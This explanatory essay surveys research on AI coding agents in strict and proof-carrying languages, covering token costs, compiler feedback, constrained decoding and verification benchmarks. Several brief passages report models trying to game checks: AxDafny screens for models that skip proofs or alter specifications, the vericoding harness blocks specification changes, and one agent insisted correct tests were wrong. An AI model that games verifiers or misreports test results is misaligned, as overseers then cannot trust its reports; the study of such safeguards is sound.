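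Rust also has ownership rules. Each value has a single owning variable, and the program frees the value's memory when that variable goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value. Any number may read it at once, but while one is allowed to change it, no other part may read or change it.

The following function should cut a four-letter label from the front of a message and report whether the label was "HIGH". It is a shortened version of an example from Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*:

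```rust
fn is_urgent(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    tag.starts_with("HIGH")
}
```

The variable `tag` borrows the first four characters without copying them. The next line removes those characters from the message, although the last line still needs them. The compiler rejects the program because it changes the message while a borrowed view is in use. The objection is sound. If the message were "HIGHdisk full", removing the label would move the remaining text forward, and `tag` would then refer to "disk". A C compiler would accept an equivalent program. To repair the Rust version, the author copies the label first:

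```rust
    let tag = msg[..4].to_string();
```

In Python, `msg[:4]` always makes a copy, so the problem never comes up. Rust's rules also exclude some harmless programs. For example, the compiler rejects a program that holds mutable references to the first and second elements of a list at the same time, because it does not check that the two positions differ.

When models write Rust, they mismatch types and omit imports more often than they break the ownership rules, which are the language's best-known difficulty. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) studied programs that seven mostly older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, wrote for the same contest problems in four compiled languages. Of the 52,669 programs that failed to compile, 23,416 were in Rust, almost twice as many as in C. With the basic prompt, 43% of the Rust compile errors were mismatched types, 21% were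 missing imports and 17% were violations of the ownership rules.

Rust also had the most programs that compiled but then failed with an error during testing, 11,038 against 5,605 in C++. This doesn't necessarily mean the Rust programs were worse, because Rust is designed to stop a program that reads past the end of a list, whereas a C++ program may carry on with meaningless data. Elementary mistakes seem to become much rarer in better models. In C++, Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,486 compile errors from Qwen2.5-14B and 102 from the newer GPT-OSS-120B.

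### The same problems in four languages

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (July 2026), Wu, Anderson and Guha measured how many more tokens agents use in stricter languages. They gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, 2,000 runs in all. Each agent had a command line, all the tests and a script to run them. The researchers left the tests visible because people who use agents rarely hide tests from them. A run ended when the agent submitted a program, or after 40 turns or ten minutes.

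Some problems take many times more tokens than others in any language, so the researchers compared languages on the same problem. For each AI model they fitted the equation

log(output tokens) = *a* + *b*(language) + *u*(problem) + error.

Here *a* is the usual level in Python, *u* is higher for harder problems, and *b* is the effect of the language, which is zero for Python. Because the equation uses logarithms, e raised to the power *b* is the ratio of token use to that in Python, so a *b* of 0.26 means a ratio of 1.30. The choice of problem accounted for 73–97% of the remaining variation between runs.

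| | Java ÷ Python | Rust ÷ Python | OCaml ÷ Python | Solved in Python, Java, Rust, OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 100, 99, 98, 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 92, 96, 96, 95% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 100, 97, 97, 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 84, 79, 84, 77% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 84, 82, 86, 62% |

All the ratios differ significantly from 1 except Gemma's for Java and Rust. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any draft passed every test, even if the agent later broke the code.

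Scarce training data cannot fully explain why models use more tokens in stricter languages. After deduplication, The Stack v2 contains about 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python, 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml. Yet GPT-5.5 used 30% more tokens in Java than in Python, the same increase as in OCaml. Post-training may have favoured Python, so Java's rules may not account for all of the 30%.

GPT-5.5 spent few of the extra tokens fixing code that the compiler had rejected. In an automatic classification that the researchers reviewed by hand, bug fixing made up less than 1% of its output in Java and Rust. It also used less hidden reasoning in Java than in Python, with a median of 198 reasoning tokens against 244.

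The three open models' finished programs were longer in Java (a median of 276 tokens) than in Python (190). If GPT-5.5's programs differed in length by a similar amount, that would explain about a third of the difference between its median run in Java (890 tokens) and in Python (643). GPT-5.5 also ran Python code as a scratchpad on 18% of the Java problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 27% of the OCaml problems. This is a milder form of the metaprogramming that strong agents used to write Brainfuck.

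### Typical cost and total cost

The token cost ratio describes a typical problem, but the total number of tokens for a large batch depends heavily on the few hardest problems. Suppose each of nine easy problems takes an agent 500 tokens in Python and 650 in a strict language. A tenth problem takes 20,000 tokens in Python and 19,000 in the strict language. The regression works with the logarithms of the ratios and gives each problem equal weight, so it gives a token cost ratio of about 1.26. But the total rises by only 1.4%, from 24,500 tokens to 24,850.

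Real runs are similarly uneven. In Python, Sonnet 4.6 used 1,348 tokens in its median run but 5,630 on average. Wu and colleagues therefore also report tokens per success, which includes the tokens from failed runs. Dividing those figures by the Python figure for the same model gives:

| Tokens per success ÷ Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
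| GLM-5.2 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.43 |

GPT-5.5 used 30% more tokens in OCaml than in Python on a typical problem, but only 9% more per successful solution. Sonnet 4.6 used 28% more tokens in OCaml on a typical problem, but 7% fewer per successful solution.

A company that pays for thousands of tasks should care more about the total cost, and a person waiting for one answer should care more about the typical cost. But the totals are much less certain because a few long runs among 100 can determine them, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Sonnet's figures are weak evidence that strict languages save money, but they show that the total need not rise even when the cost of typical problems increases significantly.

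### When a weaker model gets stuck

Gemma solved 62% of the problems in OCaml and at least 82% in each of the other languages. Wu and colleagues ran the tests on every draft and found that 92% of Gemma's failing OCaml drafts did not compile. The other 8% compiled but gave a wrong answer, so a failed draft rarely showed whether Gemma's method worked.

Gemma often wrote one draft after another without changing any test result. This happened 1,196 times in OCaml, and in 31% of those cases Gemma had returned to a program it had already tried, sometimes character for character. On one problem it was stuck for 14 drafts with the same algorithm, and for several turns it alternated between two failed versions. Then it identified the type error, and the same algorithm passed every test. Gemma went from being stuck in OCaml to passing all the tests 53 times, and 60% of those recoveries came from a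 focused repair of an error it had named.

Gemma reached the 40-turn limit on 22 OCaml problems and Qwen on 11, but neither reached it in any other language. Gemma got stuck at least once on 71% of the problems in OCaml, compared with 15% in Rust and 15% in Python. Rust also has a strict type checker, and it adds ownership rules, so strictness alone doesn't produce these loops. The more likely reason Gemma could not act on the compiler's errors is that OCaml is scarce in the training data.

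In a lax language, an agent can also waste tokens revising a program that is already correct. In Python, Gemma's median successful run used 1,820 tokens to reach a correct program and 3,628 afterwards, often on cosmetic changes or needless speed improvements. On one problem, Gemma had a correct program by its second turn but kept revising it until time ran out and never submitted it. Such revisions raise Gemma's Python baseline, which lowers the ratios calculated from it.

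All these figures come from short, self-contained problems with complete tests. They do not include any benefit from strict languages catching mistakes that the tests miss.

### Adding only a checker

Java and Python differ in much more than their type checkers, so it is cleaner to compare the same language with and without a checker. Yusuke Endoh, one of the developers of Ruby, ran such a test in March 2026 and described it in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* The agent Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a small version of the version-control program Git, building four commands from an empty folder and then adding four more. Endoh repeated both stages 20 times in each of 13 languages, and also in Python with the type checker mypy and in Ruby with the type checker Steep, for a total of 600 runs.

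| Both stages together | Average time | Average cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |
| Python | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| Python with mypy | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| JavaScript | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| TypeScript | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
| Java | 115 s | $0.50 | 303 |
| Rust | 114 s | $0.54 | 303 |
| Lua | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
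| Haskell | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |

Adding mypy in strict mode raised the cost of the Python program by half and the time by two thirds. The agent had to add type annotations throughout the program, run the checker and correct what it rejected, and the experiment didn't measure these tasks separately. Steep, a type checker for Ruby, more than doubled both the cost and the time. Endoh suggests that Claude may know Steep less well than mypy, in which case scarce training data would explain part of the increase. Some of the increase may also have been a one-off, because Steep made the first stage take 3.2 times as long as in plain Ruby but the second only twice as long, whereas mypy's effect was about the same in both.

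The agent passed all the tests in every run with mypy or Steep, as it did in plain Python and Ruby, so the checkers gave no measurable benefit in this experiment. Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. In one of the Rust failures, the agent insisted that the tests were wrong.

Lua and Perl have no strict type checker, yet programs in both cost slightly more to write than programs in Rust. Haskell programs were nearly as short as Ruby ones but cost twice as much, which Endoh attributes to more reasoning. Comparing languages therefore doesn't separate the effect of strictness from the effects of familiarity and program length.

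Mypy added $0.19 and 51 seconds. At a wage of $35 an hour, 51 seconds of a programmer's time costs about $0.50, so the wait costs more than the tokens if the programmer sits through it. Endoh considers a twofold difference important because programmers work in many short rounds with an agent and competitors may be working at the faster pace, but concedes that the difference would no longer matter if both waits fell to a second or less.

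The programs are probably too small to show the benefit of static types. A type checker helps most when someone changes one part of a large program and has forgotten what another part requires. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* reports the objection that few useful prototypes are as short as 200 lines, and a commenter's point that the initial saving could be lost if the code is hard to change later. Endoh agrees that static types may be worthwhile in larger projects, and says a fair large-scale test in 15 configurations would be hard to design. The second stage of the experiment required the agent to change existing code, but only 100 to 300 lines that it had written minutes earlier.

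### Repairs in a company's code

There is much less evidence about later repairs. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers eight weeks of work on a Taiwanese company's AI platform, which has web pages in TypeScript and server code mostly in Python. The developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for the first four weeks and the open models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 for the next four. Commits, or saved sets of changes, were counted as repairs if their messages contained a word such as "fix" or "bug".

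| Share of commits that were repairs | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus | 42% (20 of 48) | 48% (46 of 95) |
| With GLM | 63% (50 of 79) | 87% (198 of 228) |

Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's compiler caught errors while the agent was still working, so fewer needed a separate repair later. They add that the gap between the languages is not statistically significant for either model. This is right for Opus. For GLM, a standard test on their counts puts the gap at about 4.6 standard errors, which would be highly significant if commits were independent. But one developer made all the commits, and one faulty change can lead to a string of repairs, so they are not independent. The longest unbroken run of repairs in the GLM period was 58 commits.

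A more basic problem with the comparison is that both languages had a type checker, since the company required its Python code to pass mypy. In one of the paper's examples of faulty Python, mypy caught the error. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between web pages and server code more than the presence of types. The developer was also the paper's first author and knew what the study was testing. The figures are compatible with the claim that static types reduce the need for repairs, but they give it little support.

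### Three ways to enforce the rules

How much a model loses by working in a strict language also depends on when it gets feedback that it has broken a rule. In the simplest setup, the model writes a whole file, the compiler checks it, and the model receives the errors and tries again. This works with any model and compiler, but one early mistake can affect everything written after it and produce a long list of errors with a single cause.

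Constrained decoding checks each token and blocks any that would make it impossible to complete a valid program. In the Rust example above, the first three lines pass. The word `tag` on the fourth line also passes, because it could be the start of a longer name defined later in the program. A full stop after `tag` would end the name, so it would have to refer to the borrowed text. That would make the conflict unavoidable, so the decoder blocks it. The model gets no explanation and cannot go back and change the second line to copy the label, so it has to continue with some unlikely name.

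This method also requires the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest closed models do not provide. It needs a checker that can handle unfinished programs, but ordinary compilers handle only complete ones. Rust's compiler-related code exceeds 600,000 lines, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues know of no constrained decoder for Rust. Existing decoders enforce only grammar or a limited set of type rules.

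The researchers' method, generative compilation, gives the model ordinary compiler errors while it is still writing. A small program closes the open brackets in the unfinished text and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. The normal Rust compiler then checks the result. If it finds an error that no continuation could repair, the system stops the model, shows it the unfinished program with the error, and lets it start again. For a simplified core of Rust, they proved in Lean that the method never rejects a beginning that could still become a valid program.

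They tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task: translating libraries from C, and writing small tools with library functions that had recently changed. The averages over the 14 combinations of model and task were:

| | No compiler feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during and after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with compile errors | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Programs that passed the tests | 26% | 60% | 63% |
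| Added time per program | – | 233 s | 135 s |

Ordinary feedback accounts for most of the improvement. Feedback during writing further reduced compile errors and saved time, mainly for models that needed many attempts. On the translation task, Kimi K2.7's compile errors fell from 39% to 11% and its share of correct programs rose from 40% to 54%. For the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, compile errors on the same task fell from 7.5% to 2.6%, but correct programs rose only from 61.0% to 62.3%, because more than a third of its programs still failed the tests. Its average time across both tasks hardly changed. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, solved fewer of the changed-library tasks with feedback during writing than with ordinary feedback, though the difference was not significant.

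The method saved time because the model abandoned bad drafts early. On average, the method found an unrecoverable error a third of the way through a file. Its error messages were also shorter, listing an average of 5.5 separate errors, compared with 13.8 for completed files.

Getting Rust to compile was much harder in these tasks than in the contest problems of Wu and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 rarely had to repair its code. The researchers chose these tasks because Rust compile errors are frequent in such work. Without compiler feedback, even Opus 4.8's code failed to compile about half the time. A rule that requires Rust should be judged by what agents achieve when they can use the compiler, since nobody would withhold it in practice.

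### The dispute over forced formats

Whether constrained decoding harms a model's reasoning has been disputed since 2024. Most of the experiments concern data formats, chiefly JSON, which programs use to exchange labelled fields. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by researchers at Appier, reported that format restrictions, especially constrained decoding, can hinder reasoning, although they improved accuracy when a model only had to choose a category. In November 2024, Kurt's *Say What You Mean* disputed this on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding. Its main objection was that the experiments had not compared constrained and unconstrained answers on equal terms.

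Later experiments tested requesting a format separately from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking six open models for a format without enforcing it lowered their scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when the model reasoned freely before putting its answer into the required format. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost no loss when the format was only requested. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the decoder forced it to write XML, another data format.

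Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a more elaborate format, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step of the solution. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without it, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%. Fan traces most of Haiku's loss to answers cut off by the token limit, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, lost 28 points even with a much higher limit. In another test, GPT-4o mini had to answer through a function call and usually wrote no reasoning, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. Even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96% to 91% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

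*The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may produce a valid record that contains the wrong answer. A program that checks only the format would accept it.

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested open models with the same prompt and the same required format, with and without the constraint. Under these conditions constrained decoding matched or improved the scores. They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose that a model has finished reasoning and is about to write an answer. Let *P* be the probability that it writes a particular correct answer, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the shares of probability that the permitted tokens hold at each step of that answer. Blocking the other tokens changes the probability to

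*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).

Each *Z* is at most 1, so the result cannot be smaller than *P*. If a one-token answer has a probability of 60% and forbidden tokens have a combined probability of 15%, the constraint raises the answer's probability to 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. The argument assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. It does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which Nguyen and colleagues say can help or harm.

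The same argument would apply to a perfect constrained decoder for Rust. With the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, every correct program that the compiler accepts would become at least as likely as before. But the formula compares the decoder with a single unchecked attempt. In practice, a Rust programmer's alternative is an agent that reads the compiler's error, goes back to the second line and copies the label. A decoder that only works forwards cannot go back to change an earlier line.

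## Code that must carry a proof

When the Rust compiler rejects a program, its message usually points to the line that needs changing. A verifier's error is harder to act on because the program may be wrong, or it may be correct but lack a fact that the proof needs. Finding those facts is most of the work of proving, and an agent must do it while also writing in an unfamiliar language and satisfying a type checker.

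### One loop and its invariant

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a Dafny method that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. A close variant reads:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
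    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The loop may run any number of times, so Dafny cannot follow it pass by pass and relies on the invariants instead. The invariants must meet three conditions, which *SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out for its own system.

The invariants must be true at the start, when both variables are 0. The equation holds because 0 = 0 × 1 / 2, and 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* holds because the precondition requires that *n* is not negative.

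Each pass must preserve them. Suppose they hold and the loop runs once more, which means that *k* < *n*. The pass raises *k* by one and adds the new value to *total*, so *total* becomes

*k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2.

This is the same formula with *k* + 1 in place of *k*. Since *k* was a whole number below *n*, *k* + 1 is at most *n*.

When the loop ends, the invariants must imply the postcondition. The loop stops when *k* is no longer below *n*. By the first invariant, *k* is not above *n* either, so *k* = *n*, and the second invariant becomes *total* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

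Dafny sends each condition to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. For the second condition, the solver searches for values that make the invariants true before a pass through the loop and false after it. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the condition holds. If it finds some, or stops without an answer, Dafny reports an error.

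An invariant can be true on every pass and still fail this check. In the method above, *total* never becomes negative. But if `total >= 0` were the only invariant, the solver would have to allow for *k* = −10 and *total* = 0, and one pass from there gives *total* = −9. The invariant doesn't exclude those starting values, even though real runs never reach them. The check succeeds once the author adds that *k* is not negative. An agent that has found a true and relevant fact may therefore still get the same error as before.

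Verus works the same way on Rust programs, but the proof must also rule out integer overflow. If *total* is an unsigned 32-bit number, the sum fits only for *n* up to 92,681, so the author must state that limit as a precondition or use a larger type. Invariants do not slow the finished program in either language. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that such "ghost" code guides the prover and has no effect when the program runs.

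In Lean the author supplies the steps. A version of the same function and its proof, using the mathematics library mathlib, might be:

```lean
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

theorem sumTo_spec (n : Nat) : 2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [sumTo, Nat.mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

Here `ih` is the induction hypothesis, the assumption that the formula holds for *k*, and it serves the same purpose as the invariant in Dafny. Dafny's solver needs no instructions for the remaining steps, but in this proof the line beginning `rw` unfolds the definition, multiplies out and applies the hypothesis, and the tactic `ring` then finishes the algebra.

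Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *VERINA* that Lean's approach has an advantage for language models. Solvers handle only certain kinds of problem and give little information about why they failed, and a small change to a program can break a proof that used to work. Lean shows what remains to be proved after every step, so a model can find the step that went wrong.

### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

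The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The team kept 10,868 of them for its experiments after checking that they compiled and were of reasonable quality.

The models filled the holes in each file with code, helper lemmas and proof steps, and could use the verifier's error messages to repair a failed answer. They had five attempts, or ten on a hard set of problems on arithmetic with very large numbers. A script inserted each answer into a clean copy of the file, so a model could not change the specification unnoticed.

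| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The benchmark's well-known results of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the first row. A developer using one model would have got the second.

The tasks differ between the table's columns, so the totals don't reliably rank the languages. The Lean column includes 603 tasks written in a notation that was new to Lean at the time, and the nine models together solved 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, Lean's total would be 33%. The researchers also left 4,006 Lean tasks out of the total because the specifications were weak. The models solved 41.8% of these, so including them would bring the total to 36%.

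Even when tasks have a common origin, a model usually translated them from one language into the others. These three sets each started in a different language:

| Solved by at least one model | Original language | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | Verus | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| VERINA | Lean | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| BigNum | Dafny | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Verus is well ahead of Lean on the first two sets and behind it on the third. When the researchers read some of the solved BigNum tasks in Verus, they found specifications that no longer matched the Dafny originals. A bad translation can make a task trivial or much harder, which can skew the comparison in either direction.

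Dafny leads in every set, so it was probably the easiest of the three for 2025 models. The size of its lead is much less certain, and some of it came from the test procedure. A person writing in Lean constantly sees what is left to prove, but the models received this information at most five times per task, or ten on BigNum. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training in Lean was mainly on mathematics.

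### The same specifications with more attempts

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), Yao used the Lean versions of these three sets, 423 specifications in all. Yao left out most of the others because a model had derived their specifications from documentation or Python code. In 2025, the nine models together had solved 31% of the 423.

Yao first repeated the old procedure on newer models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved. Yao then let the models reason before answering, see their earlier attempts and search mathlib for useful theorems. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

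Solving more tasks did not cost much more per task. At list prices, GPT-5.4's run under the old procedure cost $23.57, or about $0.23 for each of its 104 solutions. The ten-call run cost $65.06, or about $0.26 for each of its 255 solutions. Tokens per success fell from around 50,000 to 43,000. However, Yao's figures for the second run exclude the cost of rereading the earlier conversation, so a real bill would be higher.

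Weaker models improved as well. GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 0% under the old procedure to 36.6% with ten calls, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.9% to 19.4%. The old procedure also put some models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to proving. It accepted only the first block of code in an answer, but more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained several blocks, with later ones correcting earlier ones.

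So the 27% figure is a poor guide to what an agent could do in Lean by mid-2026, at least on short functions with fairly good specifications. The models could already produce the proofs when given enough room to think and retry, and GPT-5.4 was not the strongest model even then.

VERINA, one of the three sets, consists of 189 tasks in Lean, with a median of nine lines of code. When Ye and colleagues introduced it in 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in one try but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. Goedel Prover V2, a model specialised in proofs, completed 11.2%. With up to 64 rounds of corrections, the best result was 20.1%.

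GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of VERINA in Yao's ten-call runs. In the 50-call runs it failed on 21 of the 423 tasks, so it solved at least 89% of VERINA even if all 21 failures were in that set. Yao's models wrote the program as well as the proof, so they could pick an algorithm that was easy to reason about, which a prover working on finished code cannot do.

Results are lower on CLEVER, which adapts 161 elementary programming problems to Lean. In the full task, a model starts from an English description and must also write the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a May 2026 audit of the benchmark, reports that later work has attempted only parts of this task. Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised system, completed 54.0% of the correctness proofs for programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked. General-purpose reasoning models completed at most 23.6%. Yao's results suggest that a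 larger budget might raise the general-purpose models' score considerably, but the audit reports no test of this.

Verus users have seen a similar change. On VeriContest, a set of Rust contest problems, the best model in the original evaluation proved 14% of the problems on the first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that every current frontier model proved nearly all of a ten-theorem sample after the problems were translated into Lean.

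Training on verifier feedback can also help. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models on Dafny tasks, rewarding programs that the verifier accepted. After Tan removed tasks with defective specifications, several rounds of feedback per task raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### From 68% to 96% on DafnyBench

DafnyBench poses a narrower problem. It takes 782 finished Dafny programs and deletes their invariants and assertions. The model gets the code and the specification, and must restore enough annotations for the verifier to accept the program.

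| | Date | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | June 2024 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 89.2% |
| At least one of seven models | September 2025 | 96.8% |
| DafnyPro | 2026 | 86.2% |
| AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 92.7% |

Single-model scores rose from 68% to 89% in a little over a year. Bursuc and colleagues describe the progress as a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts a program as solved if any of seven models solved it. Pooling results this way can raise a score a great deal. For example, two models that each solve 80% of the tasks would together solve 96% if their failures were unrelated.

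This also explains how AxDafny could set a record with 92.7%. Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point lead over DafnyPro's 86.2%, which they treat as the strongest earlier result for restoring annotations. Their table of earlier results does not list Opus 4.1's 89.2%, which AxDafny beats by 3.5 points. The pooled 96.8% is higher than AxDafny's score, but it combines results from more than one system.

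AxDafny reaches its score by having a model revise its work over repeated rounds. The model proposes a file, and simple checks confirm that it has kept the specification and avoided Dafny's ways of skipping proofs. Dafny then tries to verify the file, and a second model looks for subtler cheating. The first model receives the feedback, along with a running notebook of lessons from earlier rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% in a single attempt, and repeated rounds added 24 points, most of them within the first five rounds. They raised GPT-5.5's score from 54.6% to 88.9%.

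DafnyBench is no longer a good test of how much an agent loses when it must prove its code correct. Its tasks come with the algorithm already chosen, which is the hardest creative step. Part of the collection also came from public code on GitHub, so newer models may have been trained on the complete programs.

### Contest programs that are proved but slow

For a harder test, Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny and had the model write everything, including the program and the invariants.

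| Verified | Easy (100) | Medium (100) | Hard (50) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13% | 14% | 4% | 11.6% |
| AxDafny | 75% | 52% | 28% | 56.4% |

Unlike on DafnyBench, the success rate kept climbing in later rounds, which suggests that 20 rounds was not the limit.

The researchers then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the contest's original tests. Of the 75 easy problems with a verified solution, only 32 passed. Another 39 ran out of time and four ran out of memory. On the medium problems, six of 52 passed, and none of the failures at either level was a wrong answer.

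On the 200 easy and medium problems, AxDafny produced a verified program for 127, and 38 of those were also fast enough. Some of the slowness comes from translating Dafny into Python, because the translated code uses sets and dictionaries that are slower than Python's own. But the specifications also didn't require speed, and a slow, obvious algorithm is easier to prove correct than a fast, intricate one, so an agent that must deliver a proof has a reason to choose the slow one. A benchmark that counts only verified programs doesn't measure this part of the performance loss.

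Results depend heavily on how hard the problems are. Liu and colleagues' system, which also used GPT-5.5, verified 91.6% of 178 Dafny tasks given in plain English, but only 45 of those tasks needed loop invariants or supporting lemmas.

### The same tests through Dafny and in Python

None of these results measures the loss against an ordinary language, but one early experiment did. In *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) built a chatbot that wrote Dafny, verified it and compiled it to Python, showing the user only English and Python. They compared the chatbot with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing Python directly, and judged both by the tests for the 164 Python exercises in HumanEval.

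The model solved 86% of the exercises in Python and 77% by way of Dafny, but part of that nine-point loss had nothing to do with proving. In 20 of the 37 Dafny failures, the model never produced a candidate solution, mostly because it could not get its code verified. In the other 17, it delivered a program that failed the tests. Only about half of those programs used a wrong algorithm. Some of the others failed because of ambiguous instructions or a mismatch between the languages. For instance, Dafny lists cannot mix numbers and text as Python lists can, so the compiled program returned special objects that the tests did not recognise.

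Li and colleagues calculate that the success rate would have been about 88% if the chatbot had written ordinary Python whenever it failed to produce a Dafny program. That is about three more exercises than it solved with Python alone, too few to show that Dafny helps. But the loss depends heavily on how strict the rule is. A developer who insisted on a proof every time would have lost the full nine points, while one who accepted unproved code when necessary would have lost nothing in test results but gone without the guarantee on about one exercise in eight.

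The verifier also exposed a user's mistake. In a demonstration, Li and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each term is the sum of three earlier ones, but deliberately mistyped one of the three as the term four places back. The definition then referred to a term before the start of the sequence, which Dafny does not allow. The model made up an extra starting value to fix this and mentioned it in its English summary. The user could then correct the typo before the chatbot wrote any Python.

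Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and at the time GitHub had only 409 projects with Dafny code, compared with more than 15 million with Python. Models have since improved on DafnyBench, so a current model would probably leave far fewer than 20 of these exercises unfinished.

### The seL4 kernel and 123 open-source libraries

Before language models, proof took so much work that only a few critical programs justified it. The operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. The ratio is often lower. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts it at eight to one for CompCert, a C compiler proved to translate programs correctly.

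The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that language models would change this. He argues in *Prediction* (2025) that proofs suit these models because an invented step does no harm. The checker rejects it, and the agent has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on enormous numbers of generated inputs. A small test program passes each input to the library. For each of 239 such programs, Claude proved that the program finishes normally on every permitted input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

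According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a design with a comparatively simple instruction set. It does not cover parts of a library that none of the test programs use.

The property is also much weaker than the one proved for seL4, which is that the kernel behaves as its specification describes. An image-reading library could return a blank picture every time and still satisfy a rule against crashing. But "finishes normally" means the same for every library, so nobody had to write 123 separate specifications. The project is therefore good evidence that models can take over proving, but it gives almost no evidence about whether they can write specifications.

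Claude's proofs are also very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total of 180 million lines, which is about 1.5 million per library and 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Claude wrote them, so their length doesn't measure human labour, but a computer still has to check them and no person will ever read them all. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the checker, the statement of the property and the model of the processor.

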